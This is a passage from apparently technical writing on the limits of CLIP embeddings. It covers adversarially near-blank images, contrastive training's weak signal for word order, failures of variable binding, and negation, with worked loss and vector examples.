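In 2024, Tong and colleagues drew attention to clearly different photographs with nearly identical CLIP embeddings. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes more extreme cases, artificial images that are almost entirely white but have been optimised until their embeddings closely match that of a real photograph. If one of these images fades gradually into the photograph, the similarity often drops sharply before it recovers, so images partway through the fade can have quite different embeddings. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) reports that, conversely,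 barely visible changes to an image can move its CLIP embedding a long way, which matches the worst-case sensitivity described in the previous section.

Captions may explain this for ordinary photographs. In the ideal solution, CLIP places two images close together if the same captions suit both. A photograph of a dog to the left of a chair and its mirror image would usually have the same caption, so their embeddings should nearly coincide. This is good pair smoothness, and it is a problem only for tasks that depend on the dog's position.

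Random negatives also do little to teach a text encoder word order. Suppose the encoder gives "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" the same embedding. For a photograph that fits one of them, this raises the loss only when both captions are in the same batch. The increase is then at most about log 2, or 0.69, if the model would otherwise have given the right caption a probability of 1. If that happens once in a thousand batches, the loss rises by an average of 0.0007, compared with a loss of 10.4 for random guessing in CLIP's batches. Pushing negatives away more strongly would help only if they differed in word order, and a low temperature cannot add such negatives to the batch.

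The behaviour of trained models is consistent with this. The search experiments by Tran and Rossetto suggested that text encoders largely ignore word order. Ramesh and colleagues report that CLIP fails to capture variable binding, meaning which property belongs to which object. They kept a separate path for the caption in unCLIP's decoder, hoping to make up for this, but found that it helped little.

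Negation shows most clearly how smoothness can be harmful. Let $s$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors that stand for streets and cars. An empty street has the embedding $s$, and a busy one $(s+c)/\sqrt2$. A good embedding for "a street without cars" would be $(s-c)/\sqrt2$, which has a similarity of 0.71 to the empty street and 0 to the busy one. If the text encoder ignores "without" and outputs $(s+c)/\sqrt2$, the similarities are 0.71 and 1, so a search returns the busy street first. The correct embedding exists on the sphere, but captions seldom mention what is absent, so the encoder has few examples to learn it from. The captions "a street with cars" and "a street without cars" also differ by only three letters, so a text encoder whose output changes little under small edits will place them close together, although their correct embeddings are perpendicular.
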